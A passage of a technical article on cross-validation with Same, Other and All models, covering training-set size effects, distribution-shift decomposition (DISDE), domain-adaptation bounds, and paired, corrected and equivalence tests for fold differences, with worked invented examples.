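The post gives only the lowest and highest difference for each data set, but arithmetic shows which subset each one belongs to. Each fold has 500 of STL10's official training images, so an average over ten folds must be a multiple of 0.02 points. Since −1.06 is a multiple of 0.02 and 1.375 is not, −1.06 belongs to the official training images and 1.375 to the other subset.

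In all four rows, the model with more training images, whether Same or Other, made fewer mistakes. Training-set size alone would produce this pattern. If subsets A and B have the same distribution, the expected error $e(n)$ depends only on the number of training images, $n$. The expected Other–Same difference is then $e(n_B) - e(n_A)$ when A is the test subset and $e(n_A) - e(n_B)$ when B is, so the two add up to zero. The observed differences average 0.16 points in STL10 and 0.07 in CIFAR10. With three or more subsets, the expected differences needn't cancel.

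Hocking and colleagues also attribute STL10's change of sign to sample size. They call both differences significant, but the p-values in the blog post are about 0.025 and 0.23, so only one is below the usual 0.05 threshold. CIFAR10 is the stronger example, with both p-values below 0.001.

The waveform data have only 300 official training rows and 500 test rows. The Other–Same difference was −2.05 points for one of these subsets (p ≈ 0.23) and +0.83 for the other (p ≈ 0.46). Either a size effect or chance could explain the change of sign. Pooling lowered the error by 2.7 points (p = 0.042) and 1.4 points (p = 0.136), and only the first reduction was significant. Hocking and colleagues take the STL10 and waveform results as evidence that both official splits were random, but the evidence for waveform is weak.

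A change of sign doesn't always come from a difference in training-set size. QMNIST, an extended version of the MNIST digits, has 60,000 images in each official set, so its Same and Other models were trained on equal numbers of images. The Other–Same difference was −0.60 points for one set and +1.00 for the other, both with p-values below 0.001. The model trained on the latter set therefore had lower error on both sets. That set's images must have been more useful for training, perhaps because they had clearer digits or fewer wrong labels, but the results don't show why.

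### Estimating one mean with help from another

A small calculation shows how training-set size and differences in pattern together affect error. Suppose subset A has 20 rows and subset B has 80. Each row is a number with variance 1, and the true means of A and B differ by $\delta$. The task is to estimate A's mean. The Same model averages A's rows, the Other model averages B's, and the All model averages all 100.

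An average of $n$ rows has variance $1/n$. The Other model is also off by $\delta$, and the All model by $0.8\delta$ because B supplies 80% of its rows. The expected squared errors are

$$\text{Same: } \frac{1}{20} = 0.05, \qquad \text{Other: } \frac{1}{80} + \delta^2 = 0.0125 + \delta^2, \qquad \text{All: } \frac{1}{100} + (0.8\delta)^2 = 0.01 + 0.64\delta^2.$$

Other has a lower error than Same when $\delta^2 < 0.0375$, which means $\delta$ below about 0.19. All has a lower error than Same when $\delta < 0.25$. When $\delta$ is between these two values, training on B's rows instead of A's raises the error on A, but adding B's rows to A's lowers it.

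If the analyst discards 60 of B's rows at random, the Other model's error becomes $0.05 + \delta^2$. The Other–Same difference is then exactly $\delta^2$, with no contribution from training-set size.

| $\delta$ | Same, 20 rows | Other, 80 rows | All, 100 rows | Other, 20 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.060 |
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0.036 | 0.090 |
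| 0.3 | 0.050 | 0.103 | 0.068 | 0.140 |

At $\delta = 0.1$, the Other model has less than half the Same model's error, even though the two means differ. So a negative Other–Same difference is not evidence that the subsets are identical. When B is the test subset, the difference is $0.0375 + \delta^2$, which is positive even if $\delta$ is zero.

### Training on equally many rows

Torralba and Efros avoided differences in training-set size by training every classifier on the same number of images. In their journal paper, Hocking and colleagues left equal-size training to future work. Agyapong's function for an equal-size comparison became part of the R package mlr3resampling in March 2026, according to the package's change log (2026).

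For each test subset and fold, the software first fits the Same, Other and All models on their full training sets. It then randomly samples the All set and the larger of the Same and Other sets down to the size of the smaller, and refits those two models, which makes five fits instead of three. The analyst compares Same with Other and All at full size and again at this common size.

In the earlier example, with 300 rows in A, 600 in B and 1,200 in C, three folds give common sizes of 200 for A, 400 for B and 600 for C. When A is the test subset and each subset is a stratum, the reduced All set keeps the original proportions, so only about 29 of its 200 rows come from A. The equal-size All–Same difference therefore measures the effect of replacing most of A's rows with rows from B and C. Pooling adds rows instead of replacing them, so the full-size difference is still the one to use when deciding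 whether to pool.

The package manual describes two settings that can affect the result. By default, the software draws one random sample per training set, so an unusual draw can create or hide a gap. Using more random seeds reduces this risk. The software also measures training-set size by the number of groups, so two training sets from the Arizona data with the same number of polygons could have very different numbers of pixels.

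Another approach is to plot error against training-set size. *Newer resamplers*, a guide to the package, does this for simulated data in which subsets A, B and C all follow the same noisy sine curve. With all 2,100 rows treated as one subset, the error of a regression tree stopped falling at about 700 training rows. The Same models for A and B have only 200 and 400 training rows, so adding rows from the other subsets should reduce their errors. The Same model for C already has 800, so extra rows should help it little. The All models did tend to have lower errors than the Same models, although the subsets differed only in size.

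### Two simulated tests

Another guide in mlr3resampling's documentation tests the equal-size comparison on two simulated data sets, again with a regression tree. Each data set has a large and a small subset, and the average output follows $\sin(x)$ in every subset.

| Data set | Large subset | Small subset | Common training size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical subsets | 80 rows, noise SD 0.1 | 40 rows, noise SD 0.1 | 36 |
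| Different subsets | 400 rows, noise SD 0.1 | 200 rows, noise SD 1.7 | 180 |

With full-size training sets, the model trained on more rows predicted significantly better in both data sets. Reducing the training sets to the same size removed the significant differences between identical subsets but not those between different subsets.

This shows that the method can separate a size effect from a difference between subsets. But the "different" subsets share the same sine curve and differ only in noise, so a persistent gap here doesn't mean that each subset needs its own rule. Rows from the small subset are noisier, which makes them worse for learning the curve, whichever subset the model will be used on. When the small subset supplies the test rows, the Other model is better even at equal size because it learned from cleaner data.

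The same thing happens with the two means. If A's rows have variance $v_A$ and B's have variance $v_B$, training on $n$ rows from each gives

$$R_{\text{Other}} - R_{\text{Same}} = \delta^2 + \frac{v_B - v_A}{n}.$$

Using training sets of equal size isolates $\delta^2$ only if the two subsets are equally noisy or $n$ is large. A negative difference at equal size is a sign that the other subsets have cleaner or more informative rows, as may be the case in QMNIST.

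The persistent gap was clearest on the large subset, partly because the guide uses root mean squared error. If a poor model adds 0.3 to the mean squared error, the root rises from 0.1 to 0.56 on the large subset but only from 1.7 to 1.79 on the small one, where most of the error is noise.

### Reading the two sizes together

Assuming that the subsets are about equally noisy, the Other–Same differences at the two sizes can be read as follows:

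| Full size | Equal size | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Clear difference | About zero | Size explains the gap. |
| Positive | Positive | The subsets differ. Size may have made the full-size gap larger or smaller. |
| About zero | Positive | The subsets differ, but extra rows from elsewhere make up for it, as when $\delta$ is about 0.19. |
| Negative | Positive | The subsets differ, and extra rows more than make up for it, as when $\delta = 0.1$. |
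| Any | Negative | Rows from elsewhere are better for training, or the result is due to chance. |

A difference can also disappear at equal training-set size because the models have too few rows to learn anything, so the reduced models also need to be compared with the featureless baseline. Results from small training sets vary more between folds, which makes a real difference easier to miss.

Sometimes the full-size result is enough to rule out a lack of training data as the cause of the gap. On KMNIST's official test set and forest fire 306, the Other models did worse than the Same models despite having at least six times as many training rows.

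The effect of sample size can also vary within a data set. In the survey of children's health, Hocking's slides show an effect on predictions for 2020 but not for 2019. Predictions for 2019 had evidently stopped improving with more rows, at least over the range of sizes tested.

The equal-size comparison ignores the fact that there may be far more data elsewhere, which matters in practice. In the two-mean example with $\delta = 0.1$, it favours A's own rows (0.050 against 0.060). But someone who has 20 rows from A and 80 from B should prefer B's average (0.023) or, better, the average of everything (0.016). The full-size comparison shows which model to use with the data available, while the equal-size comparison helps to explain why that model is better and whether collecting more local rows might change the answer.

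### Inputs, relation and class frequencies

If a gap remains at equal size, the next step is to find out how the subsets differ. The joint distribution of inputs and output can be written in two ways:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y).$$

In covariate shift, the input distribution $p(x)$ changes while the relation $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Alice and Bob's opposite curves are the reverse case, since their inputs are identical but the relation differs.

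In label shift, the class frequencies $p(y)$ change while each class looks the same. Suppose a symptom occurs in 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones at both hospitals. If half of the patients at hospital A are ill, a patient with the symptom has an 89% chance of being ill. If only 5% are ill at hospital B, that chance is 30%. The best prediction for a patient with the symptom is therefore "ill" at hospital A but "healthy" at hospital B.

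Label shift therefore usually changes $p(y \mid x)$ too, so these three kinds of shift overlap, but they call for different remedies. Someone who knows the new class frequencies can correct for label shift by adjusting the predicted probabilities. Giving more weight to training rows that resemble the new inputs can help with covariate shift. A changed relation between $x$ and $y$ usually requires new labels or an input that explains the change.

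### Apportioning the extra loss

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduces DISDE, a method that splits a model's drop in performance into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. It compares one fixed model's loss on its training distribution $P$ with its loss on a target distribution $Q$.

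Here is an invented example of a model trained at hospital A and used at hospital B:

| Age | Share of A's patients | Share of B's patients | Error at A | Error at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 80% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 65 and over | 20% | 80% | 30% | 40% |

The overall error is 14% at A and 34% at B, an increase of 20 points. To separate the causes, DISDE uses a shared mix of patients, in which each age group's share is proportional to $p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$. This gives most weight to patients who are common at both hospitals. In this example, each age group makes up half of the mix.

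1. Keeping A's error rates and moving from A's mix of patients to the shared mix raises the error from 14% to 20%.
2. Keeping the shared mix and switching from A's error rates to B's raises it from 20% to 25%.
3. Keeping B's error rates and moving from the shared mix to B's mix raises it from 25% to 34%.

The first and third steps are due to changed inputs and add up to 15 points. The second is due to a changed relation and accounts for 5. In symbols, with $r_P(x)$ and $r_Q(x)$ for the model's average loss at input $x$ under each distribution, and $S$ for the shared mix,

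$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q] - \mathbb{E}_P[r_P] = \big(\mathbb{E}_S[r_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[r_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[r_Q - r_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]\big).$$

Such a table is impossible to fill in with dozens of inputs. Cai and colleagues instead train a second classifier to tell training rows from target rows by their inputs. When there are equal numbers of both, they weight each training row by its predicted probability of being a target row, and each target row by its predicted probability of being a training row. The weighted average losses on the training and target rows estimate $\mathbb{E}_S[r_P]$ and $\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]$, respectively. The method needs only enough labelled target rows to evaluate a model.

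They tested DISDE on census data, using a model that predicts whether a person has a job. The model was trained in West Virginia and was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. DISDE attributed 6.3 points of the drop, with a standard error of about 1, to a change in the relation between the inputs and employment, and 2.1 points to a change in the inputs themselves. They had deliberately left education out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, so people with similar values on the remaining inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

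In another test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and used it on everyone. DISDE attributed 17.2 points of the drop to inputs that were rare or absent in training, and almost nothing to a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. They had created these shifts, so they knew the main cause of each, and DISDE identified it every time.

The education example also shows that the result depends on which inputs are recorded. Without education, the difference between the states appears as a difference in how the inputs relate to the outcome, but much of it would appear as a difference in the inputs themselves if education were included.

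### What the split assumes

DISDE requires inputs that occur in both distributions. If Alice's inputs are all negative and Bob's are all positive, no shared mix exists and the split isn't valid. DISDE also compares only two distributions at a time and requires a loss that is an average over rows, which excludes the F1 score.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) shows how much a related method depends on overlap. The method gives a range for each prediction and sets its width from past errors, with more weight on errors for rows that resemble the target inputs. When the new inputs lay outside the training range, it gave no finite range for 98% of rows. Using exact weights instead of estimated ones didn't help, because there were too few comparable rows. The same weighting can't detect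 a changed relation, but DISDE can because it also uses target labels.

Even with enough overlap, the split depends on the formula. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses a simpler two-term formula that first changes the inputs while keeping the old error rates, then changes the error rates. In the hospital example, applying A's error rates to B's mix of patients gives 26%, so this formula attributes 12 points to inputs and 8 to the relation, compared with 15 and 5 from DISDE. Both splits are valid, but they differ because older patients are both more common at B and harder to predict there, and the formulas divide that combined effect differently.

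The 2025 paper adds a search for subgroups whose predictions have become much worse, a decline that an average can hide. The analyst chooses in advance how large a subgroup and how large a drop must be to matter. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) divides each part of the loss among individual inputs, with measures of uncertainty. It traces the approach to economics, where researchers have long used the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition to split disparities similarly.

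These methods explain why a model does worse on a new subset than on its own training subsets. That gap includes any difference in difficulty, so none of the methods splits the Other–Same difference. In the earlier example where hospital B was harder, DISDE would attribute the entire 25-point increase to a changed relation, but the Other–Same difference of zero shows that new labels from B wouldn't help.

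The two approaches work well together because SOAK already holds out the rows that DISDE needs. The Other model leaves out the current fold of every subset, so the held-out rows from the other subsets can represent the training distribution, and the test rows can represent the target.

### When adding other rows helps

The All model gives every row the same weight, but an analyst can also count rows from other subsets for less. With the two means, the best weight on B's average is

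$$w = \frac{1/20}{1/20 + 1/80 + \delta^2}.$$

When $\delta = 0$, this is 0.8, the same as simple pooling. When $\delta = 0.3$, it is 0.33 and the expected error is 0.034, compared with 0.050 for Same and 0.068 for All. Simple pooling increases the error here, but B's rows are still useful. The fused lasso similarly lets subsets share information without treating them as identical.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, derived a more general result for classification with two classes. The learner minimises a weighted training error, with weight $\alpha$ on the test subset and $1-\alpha$ on the others. It has $m$ training rows, of which a share $\beta$ comes from the test subset. With probability at least $1-\eta$, the resulting rule $\hat{h}$ satisfies

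$$R(\hat{h}) \le R(h^*) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{1-\beta}}\,\sqrt{\frac{d\log m + \log(1/\eta)}{m}} + 2(1-\alpha)\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}D + \lambda\Big).$$

Here $R$ is the error on the test subset, $h^*$ is the best available rule for it, $c$ is a constant and $d$ measures how flexible the set of available rules is. The second term on the right accounts for the extra error from having limited data, and the third for the extra error from using data from outside the test subset.

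$D$ measures how much the inputs differ, as far as the available rules can detect. $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of errors on the two sources that a single rule can achieve. If Alice and Bob have the same inputs but opposite labels, $D$ is 0 and $\lambda$ is 1, because every case that a rule gets right for one person is wrong for the other. We can use unlabelled data to estimate $D$ but not $\lambda$.

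Same, Other and All correspond to three values of $\alpha$. With 20 rows from the test subset and 80 from elsewhere, they compare as follows:

| Model | $\alpha$ | Multiplier for limited data | Multiplier for differences between subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 1 | 2.24 | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 1.12 | 2 |
| All | 0.2 | 1 | 1.6 |

As the test subset grows, the benefit of extra rows from other subsets shrinks, but the error caused by their differences doesn't. Beyond a certain number of local rows, the bound is lowest at $\alpha = 1$, however many rows the other subsets have. In the two-mean example, the best weight on B gets smaller but never reaches zero, because a small bias $\delta$ adds only $\delta^2$ to the squared error, whereas the bound's penalty for differences grows in direct proportion to the weight on the other subsets.

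The bound is too loose for deciding whether to pool a particular data set. A linear model with the forest fire data's 46 inputs has $d = 47$. With about 4,300 training pixels, the second square root alone is about 0.30, or 30 percentage points of error, while the pooled model's measured errors were between 2% and 10%.

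## Testing a difference across folds

A model's test error varies from one fold to the next, because some folds contain harder rows and each fold's model learns from slightly different data. An Other–Same difference of two points could be a real effect or luck. Hocking and colleagues use a paired t-test on the per-fold differences to judge which it is. The test is simple and popular, but it assumes that the folds are independent, which they aren't. Statisticians disagree about how much this matters.

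### The paired t-test

For one test subset, let $d_k$ be the Other model's error minus the Same model's error in fold $k$. The test needs the mean of the $K$ differences and their standard deviation:

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(d_k-\bar d)^2}, \qquad t = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{K}}.$$

Here are invented errors, in percent, for ten folds of 100 test rows each:

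| Fold | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 10 | 14 | 8 | 17 | 12 | 9 | 15 | 11 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Other | 13 | 15 | 10 | 21 | 12 | 12 | 17 | 16 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| Difference | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 1.83 points, so the standard error of their mean is $1.83/\sqrt{10} = 0.58$ and $t = 3.46$. If the two models had the same expected error, and the ten differences were independent and roughly normal, $t$ would follow a t distribution with $K-1 = 9$ degrees of freedom. A value at least this far from zero, in either direction, would then occur about 0.7% of the time, so the two-sided p-value is $p = 0.007$.

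Both models predict the same test rows, which makes the test much more sensitive. Fold 4 was hard for both models and fold 3 was easy for both. Subtracting one error from the other removes this shared variation, because

$$\operatorname{Var}(d) = \operatorname{Var}(\text{Other}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{Same}) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(\text{Other}, \text{Same}).$$

The two rows of errors have a correlation of 0.83. An unpaired t-test ignores this correlation and gives a standard error of 1.36 points instead of 0.58. Its p-value is about 0.16, so the same two-point difference would look like chance.

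### Why the folds are not independent

The objection to this test has several steps:

1. The test estimates the variance of the mean difference as $s^2/K$. This is correct on average only if differences from separate folds are uncorrelated.
2. With ten folds, each training set consists of nine parts of the data, and any two training sets share eight of them. A few unusual rows can therefore affect most of the models in the same way.
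3. A test row in one fold is also a training row for the Same model in the other nine.
4. When shared rows push all ten differences up together, the mean rises but the spread around it stays the same.
5. The spread therefore misses part of the variance. If the missing part is positive, $t$ is too large and the test finds too many differences.

Suppose each fold difference has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$. The true variance of the mean and the average value of the test's estimate are then

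$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = \sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\rho\Big), \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{s^2}{K}\Big] = \frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{K}.$$

With ten folds and $\rho = 0.1$, the true variance is $0.19\sigma^2$ but the estimate averages $0.09\sigma^2$. Even this weak correlation makes the standard error about 31% too small.

We can't determine $\rho$ from the ten differences, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves their spread unchanged. Bengio and Grandvalet (2003) proved more generally, in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, that no formula applied to the errors from one run of K-fold cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of the variance for every possible data distribution. A formula can still work well under extra assumptions, and the methods below differ mainly in their assumptions.

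In 1998, Thomas Dietterich studied how often such tests find a difference between two equally accurate algorithms. The paired t-test on ten folds gave these false positives somewhat too often, and a t-test on repeated random splits could give them much more often. Dietterich proposed repeating two-fold cross-validation five times instead, since the two training sets in each repetition have no rows in common. The drawback is that each model is trained on only half of the data.

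### The corrected t-test

Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, keep the t-test but enlarge its standard error. They assume that the correlation between two splits equals the share of rows used for testing, $\rho = n_{\text{test}}/(n_{\text{test}}+n_{\text{train}})$. Putting this into the two formulas above gives

$$t_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\bar d}{s\,\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{K} + \dfrac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}}.$$

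With ten folds, $n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$ is 1/9 for the Same model, so the correction divides $t$ by $\sqrt{(1/10 + 1/9)/(1/10)} \approx 1.45$. In the invented example, $t$ falls from 3.46 to 2.38 and the p-value rises from 0.007 to 0.04.

Applying the same divisor to some of the p-values that Hocking and colleagues report gives:

| Comparison | Reported p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, pooling, tested on MNIST | 0.0166 | 0.07 |
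| Convolutional network, pooling, tested on EMNIST | 0.1759 | 0.34 |
| Waveform, pooling, the subset with the larger gain | 0.042 | 0.14 |
| KMNIST and vowel, Other–Same | Below 0.001 | Below 0.01 |

With ten folds, a result needs an original p-value below about 0.009 to stay under 0.05 after this correction. The large failures of transfer easily meet this threshold, but the evidence that pooling helps is much weaker, and the network's gain from adding EMNIST to MNIST is no longer significant.

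It isn't clear which training-set size to use in the formula, since the models being compared learn from different numbers of rows. In the network experiment, the All model had twice as many training images as the Same model, so its ratio is 1/18 instead of 1/9, which lowers the p-value from 0.07 to 0.04. The choice matters even more when the test subset is small. With 300 rows in A, 600 in B and 1,200 in C, ten folds give a ratio of 1/9 for A's Same model and 1/54 for its Other model, with divisors of 1.45 and 1.09. Using the Same ratio is the cautious choice, but Nadeau and Bengio's formula wasn't designed for two training sets of different sizes.

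Also, Nadeau and Bengio derived it for random resplitting, not for folds. In random resplitting, the analyst draws a new test set at random each time. Two random test sets that each contain a tenth of the data share about a tenth of their rows, and those shared rows alone produce a correlation of about 0.1. Test sets in K-fold cross-validation never overlap, so they don't have this source of correlation.

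People use the correction with cross-validation anyway. The machine learning toolkit Weka includes *PairedCorrectedTTester*, which takes a run number and a fold number for each result. In *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) describe the correction factor as heuristic and list no proof for the resulting interval. A corrected p-value is therefore useful for checking a borderline result, but it isn't an exact replacement for the original.

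### Does overlap inflate the variance?

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, dispute part of the objection. They separate two ways in which a row affects a cross-validation estimate. The row has a loss of its own when it serves as test data, and it changes other rows' losses when it helps to train their models. For $n$ independent rows and a loss averaged over rows, they show that under fairly general conditions

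$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R) \approx \frac{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_T^2 + 2\gamma_0}{n}.$$

Here $\sigma_V^2$ is the variance of a row's effect through its own loss, $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of its effect through training, and $\gamma_0$ is the covariance between the two effects. The number of folds doesn't appear in the formula. With more folds, any two training sets share more rows, but each row still has the same total weight in training, so the leading part of the variance doesn't grow. O'Connell and Speiser call the common claim that more folds increase variance through overlap "misleading". They find that, for losses averaged over rows, leave-one-out cross-validation usually has the lowest variance of any K-fold design, even though its training sets overlap the most.

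This corrects a common belief about steps 2 and 3, but the conclusion in step 5 still partly holds. The usual estimate, the variance of the test losses divided by $n$, accounts for $\sigma_V^2$ but not $\sigma_T^2 + 2\gamma_0$. The t-test has nearly the same problem, because the spread across folds doesn't reflect the covariance between them. By their covariance formula, this covariance is about $(0.99\sigma_T^2 + 2.22\gamma_0)/n$ for any two folds in ten-fold cross-validation.

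The missing part can be positive or negative. If the rows that are hardest to predict also make the fitted model worse, as outliers often do, $\gamma_0$ is positive and the standard error is too small. If the hardest rows are the most informative for training, $\gamma_0$ is negative and the standard error can be too large. So dependence between folds doesn't always produce false positives, contrary to what the original objection suggests.

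The terms that the usual formula leaves out can also be large. They made up 45% of the leading variance when O'Connell and Speiser simulated a smoothing method that predicts probabilities and scored it by the squared error of those probabilities. In other cases the terms vanish, such as when logistic regression is scored by the same smooth loss that it minimises in training. That case doesn't apply to SOAK's linear model, because Hocking and colleagues score it by its error rate or AUROC.

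When the training terms vanish, Nadeau and Bengio's correction is right for random resplitting but much too strong for folds. With ten folds, it makes the estimated variance 2.1 times as large as it should be. The network's corrected p-value of 0.07 may therefore be too high, but the published results don't show by how much.

The theory doesn't cover SOAK exactly. It assumes that all rows come from one distribution and that the splits treat them alike, whereas SOAK tests on one subset and trains the Other model on the other subsets. Test rows never enter an Other training set, so step 3 applies only to the Same and All models. This should change the covariance terms, but O'Connell and Speiser don't work out how. Repeating the cross-validation with new folds doesn't recover the missing terms, because every repetition uses the same data.

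### Using the loss on every row

The t-test reduces the data to ten numbers. Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, use the loss on every test row instead. For each row $i$, let $h_i$ be the Other model's loss minus the Same model's loss, with both models taken from the fold in which row $i$ was test data. With $n$ test rows in total, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

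$$\bar h \pm 1.96\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - \bar h)^2.$$

For right-or-wrong predictions, $h_i$ is 1 if only the Other model is wrong, −1 if only the Same model is wrong, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose that in the invented example, with 1,000 test rows, only the Other model is wrong on 28 rows and only the Same model is wrong on 8. The mean is $20/1000$, or 2 points, and $\hat\sigma^2 = 36/1000 - 0.02^2 = 0.0356$. The three methods then give:

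| Method | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 0.58 points | 0.7 to 3.3 points |
| Corrected t-test | 0.84 points | 0.1 to 3.9 points |
| Loss on every row | 0.60 points | 0.8 to 3.2 points |

Bayle and colleagues proved that their interval has the right coverage in large samples if the learning algorithm is stable enough. Roughly, the effect of replacing one training row on how the loss varies from one new case to another must be small compared with the random variation in $h_i$.

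They tested the method on particle physics and flight delay data, with sample sizes from 700 to 11,000. With well-regularised networks, shallow trees and penalised linear models, every test they tried, including the ordinary paired t-test on ten folds, had a false-positive rate below the intended 5%. Their own test was the best at detecting real improvements.

This gives some reassurance about SOAK's t-test, but less than it seems, because the false positive count covers all one-sided tests where the claimed improvement was absent, including those where the algorithm was actually worse. A false positive is less likely in those cases than in a tie, so the rate for two exactly equal algorithms could be higher.

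Their results were worse with a less regularised network and deeper trees. Every test exceeded the 5% rate except one based on a single split into training and test data. The same unstable algorithms still gave good intervals for the error of a single model. Comparing two models removes much of their shared variation, so instability in training becomes large relative to what remains.

The linear model that Hocking and colleagues used on most data sets is probably stable when a subset has thousands of rows. The stability of their convolutional network is more doubtful, because it starts from random weights and they choose its training time using a random half of the training images. This is another reason to treat the network's p-value of 0.0166 cautiously.

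Hocking and colleagues cite this method but chose the t-test for simplicity. They also say that a single split between training and test data doesn't allow a rigorous significance test. That is true of a test that needs several error rates, but a test on the losses for individual test rows is valid for the two models fitted in that split. The benefit of several folds is greater precision.

The t-test works for any measure that gives a number per fold, including AUROC. Bayle and colleagues' formula doesn't work for AUROC, because it needs a loss for each row and AUROC compares pairs of rows. The choice of folds also matters more for AUROC, because ten-fold cross-validation compares a positive case with a negative one only when both are in the same fold, which is true of about a tenth of all such pairs. O'Connell and Speiser show that this adds variance, especially when one class is rare, as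 in the autism survey.

### Which models the interval describes

The methods also estimate different quantities. Bayle and colleagues' interval is for the average difference within the $K$ pairs of models fitted in this run, while SOAK's expected losses are averages over all the training sets that the same subsets might have produced. O'Connell and Speiser's missing training terms account for the difference between the two. An interval can be correct for the fitted models and still be too narrow or too wide for the average over training sets.

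Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, consider a third quantity, the error of the model fitted to all the data. They prove that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates this error less accurately than it estimates the average error over training sets of the same size. Someone planning to use a particular model at a new hospital may care most about that model's error. The average is the better target for judging whether two subsets share a pattern, because a result from one lucky training set is weak evidence about the subsets.

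Bates and colleagues also show that the usual interval can be much too narrow. They simulated 90 rows with 1,000 inputs, only four of which mattered, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to meet the 10% target. SOAK's linear model is of the same type, but most of Hocking and colleagues' data sets have far more rows than inputs. STL10, with 13,000 images and 27,648 inputs, is the closest to this simulation. Bates and colleagues also estimated the error of only one model, and they cite earlier work showing that comparing two models is in some sense easier.

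Their remedy is nested cross-validation. The analyst sets aside one fold, runs a complete cross-validation on the remaining folds, and compares its estimate with the error on the fold set aside. Repeating this shows how accurate cross-validation is on data of this kind. In simulations, the resulting intervals had close to the intended coverage in cases where the usual intervals did not. With ten folds, each repetition takes 100 fits instead of 10, and SOAK would need these fits for every training set it compares. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) addresses this extra computation for penalised regression, the type of model that SOAK used most.

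Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues compared 13 interval methods on 19 regression and classification problems. They say that Bayle and colleagues' method "performs very well" in their experiments. It is also one of the few methods with a proof, unlike nested cross-validation and the corrected t-test. Its good performance is consistent with the 31% failure rate, because a method can do well on most problems and still fail with 90 rows and 1,000 inputs. But the benchmark covers the error of a single model on independent rows from one distribution, so it gives only indirect evidence about Other–Same differences.

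Another approach is to use bounds that don't rely on a normal approximation. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, derives upper limits on a model's error, some of which allow for dependence between folds. Such bounds are safer but often too wide for comparing similar models. Even for 1,000 independent rows, the simplest one adds 3.9 points to the measured error at 95% confidence, which is more than the two-point difference in the example.

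For most SOAK analyses, it is reasonable to report the mean difference with an interval computed from the losses on individual rows, and to check whether the corrected t-test leads to the same conclusion. If the conclusions differ, the evidence is borderline. A very small p-value from the ordinary t-test is still good evidence of a difference if the rows are independent and the algorithm is stable.

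### Showing that a difference is small

Hocking and colleagues conclude that an algorithm can learn from other subsets if the Other model's accuracy is comparable to the Same model's or better. They don't say how close counts as comparable. A large p-value doesn't show that the two accuracies are comparable, because the data may just be too noisy to reveal a difference.

In their vowel results, for example, pooling raised the error from 30.1% to 32.0% when the official training set was the test subset. The paper gives a range of p-values, 0.343 to 0.503, for this comparison and the matching one on KMNIST, and describes neither difference as significant. These p-values imply a standard error of at least 1.9 points for vowel. A 90% interval for the change in error is then at least as wide as −1.6 to 5.4 points, so pooling could have lowered the error a little or raised it by five points.

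An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before seeing the results, the analyst chooses a margin $\Delta$, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. The test starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least this large, and looks for evidence against it. With standard error $\text{SE}$, it computes

$$t_1 = \frac{\bar d + \Delta}{\text{SE}}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{\Delta - \bar d}{\text{SE}}.$$

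The first tests whether the difference is above $-\Delta$ and the second whether it is below $\Delta$. If both exceed the one-sided 5% critical value, which is 1.83 for ten folds, the analyst can call the models equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. Here are two invented results with a margin of 1 point:

| Mean difference | Standard error | p-value for a difference | 90% interval | Equivalent within 1 point? |
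|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 0.9 points | 0.75 | −1.3 to 1.9 | Not shown |
| 0.5 points | 0.2 points | 0.03 | 0.1 to 0.9 | Yes |

The ordinary t-test finds a difference only in the second case, but that is also the only case with good evidence that the difference is too small to matter.

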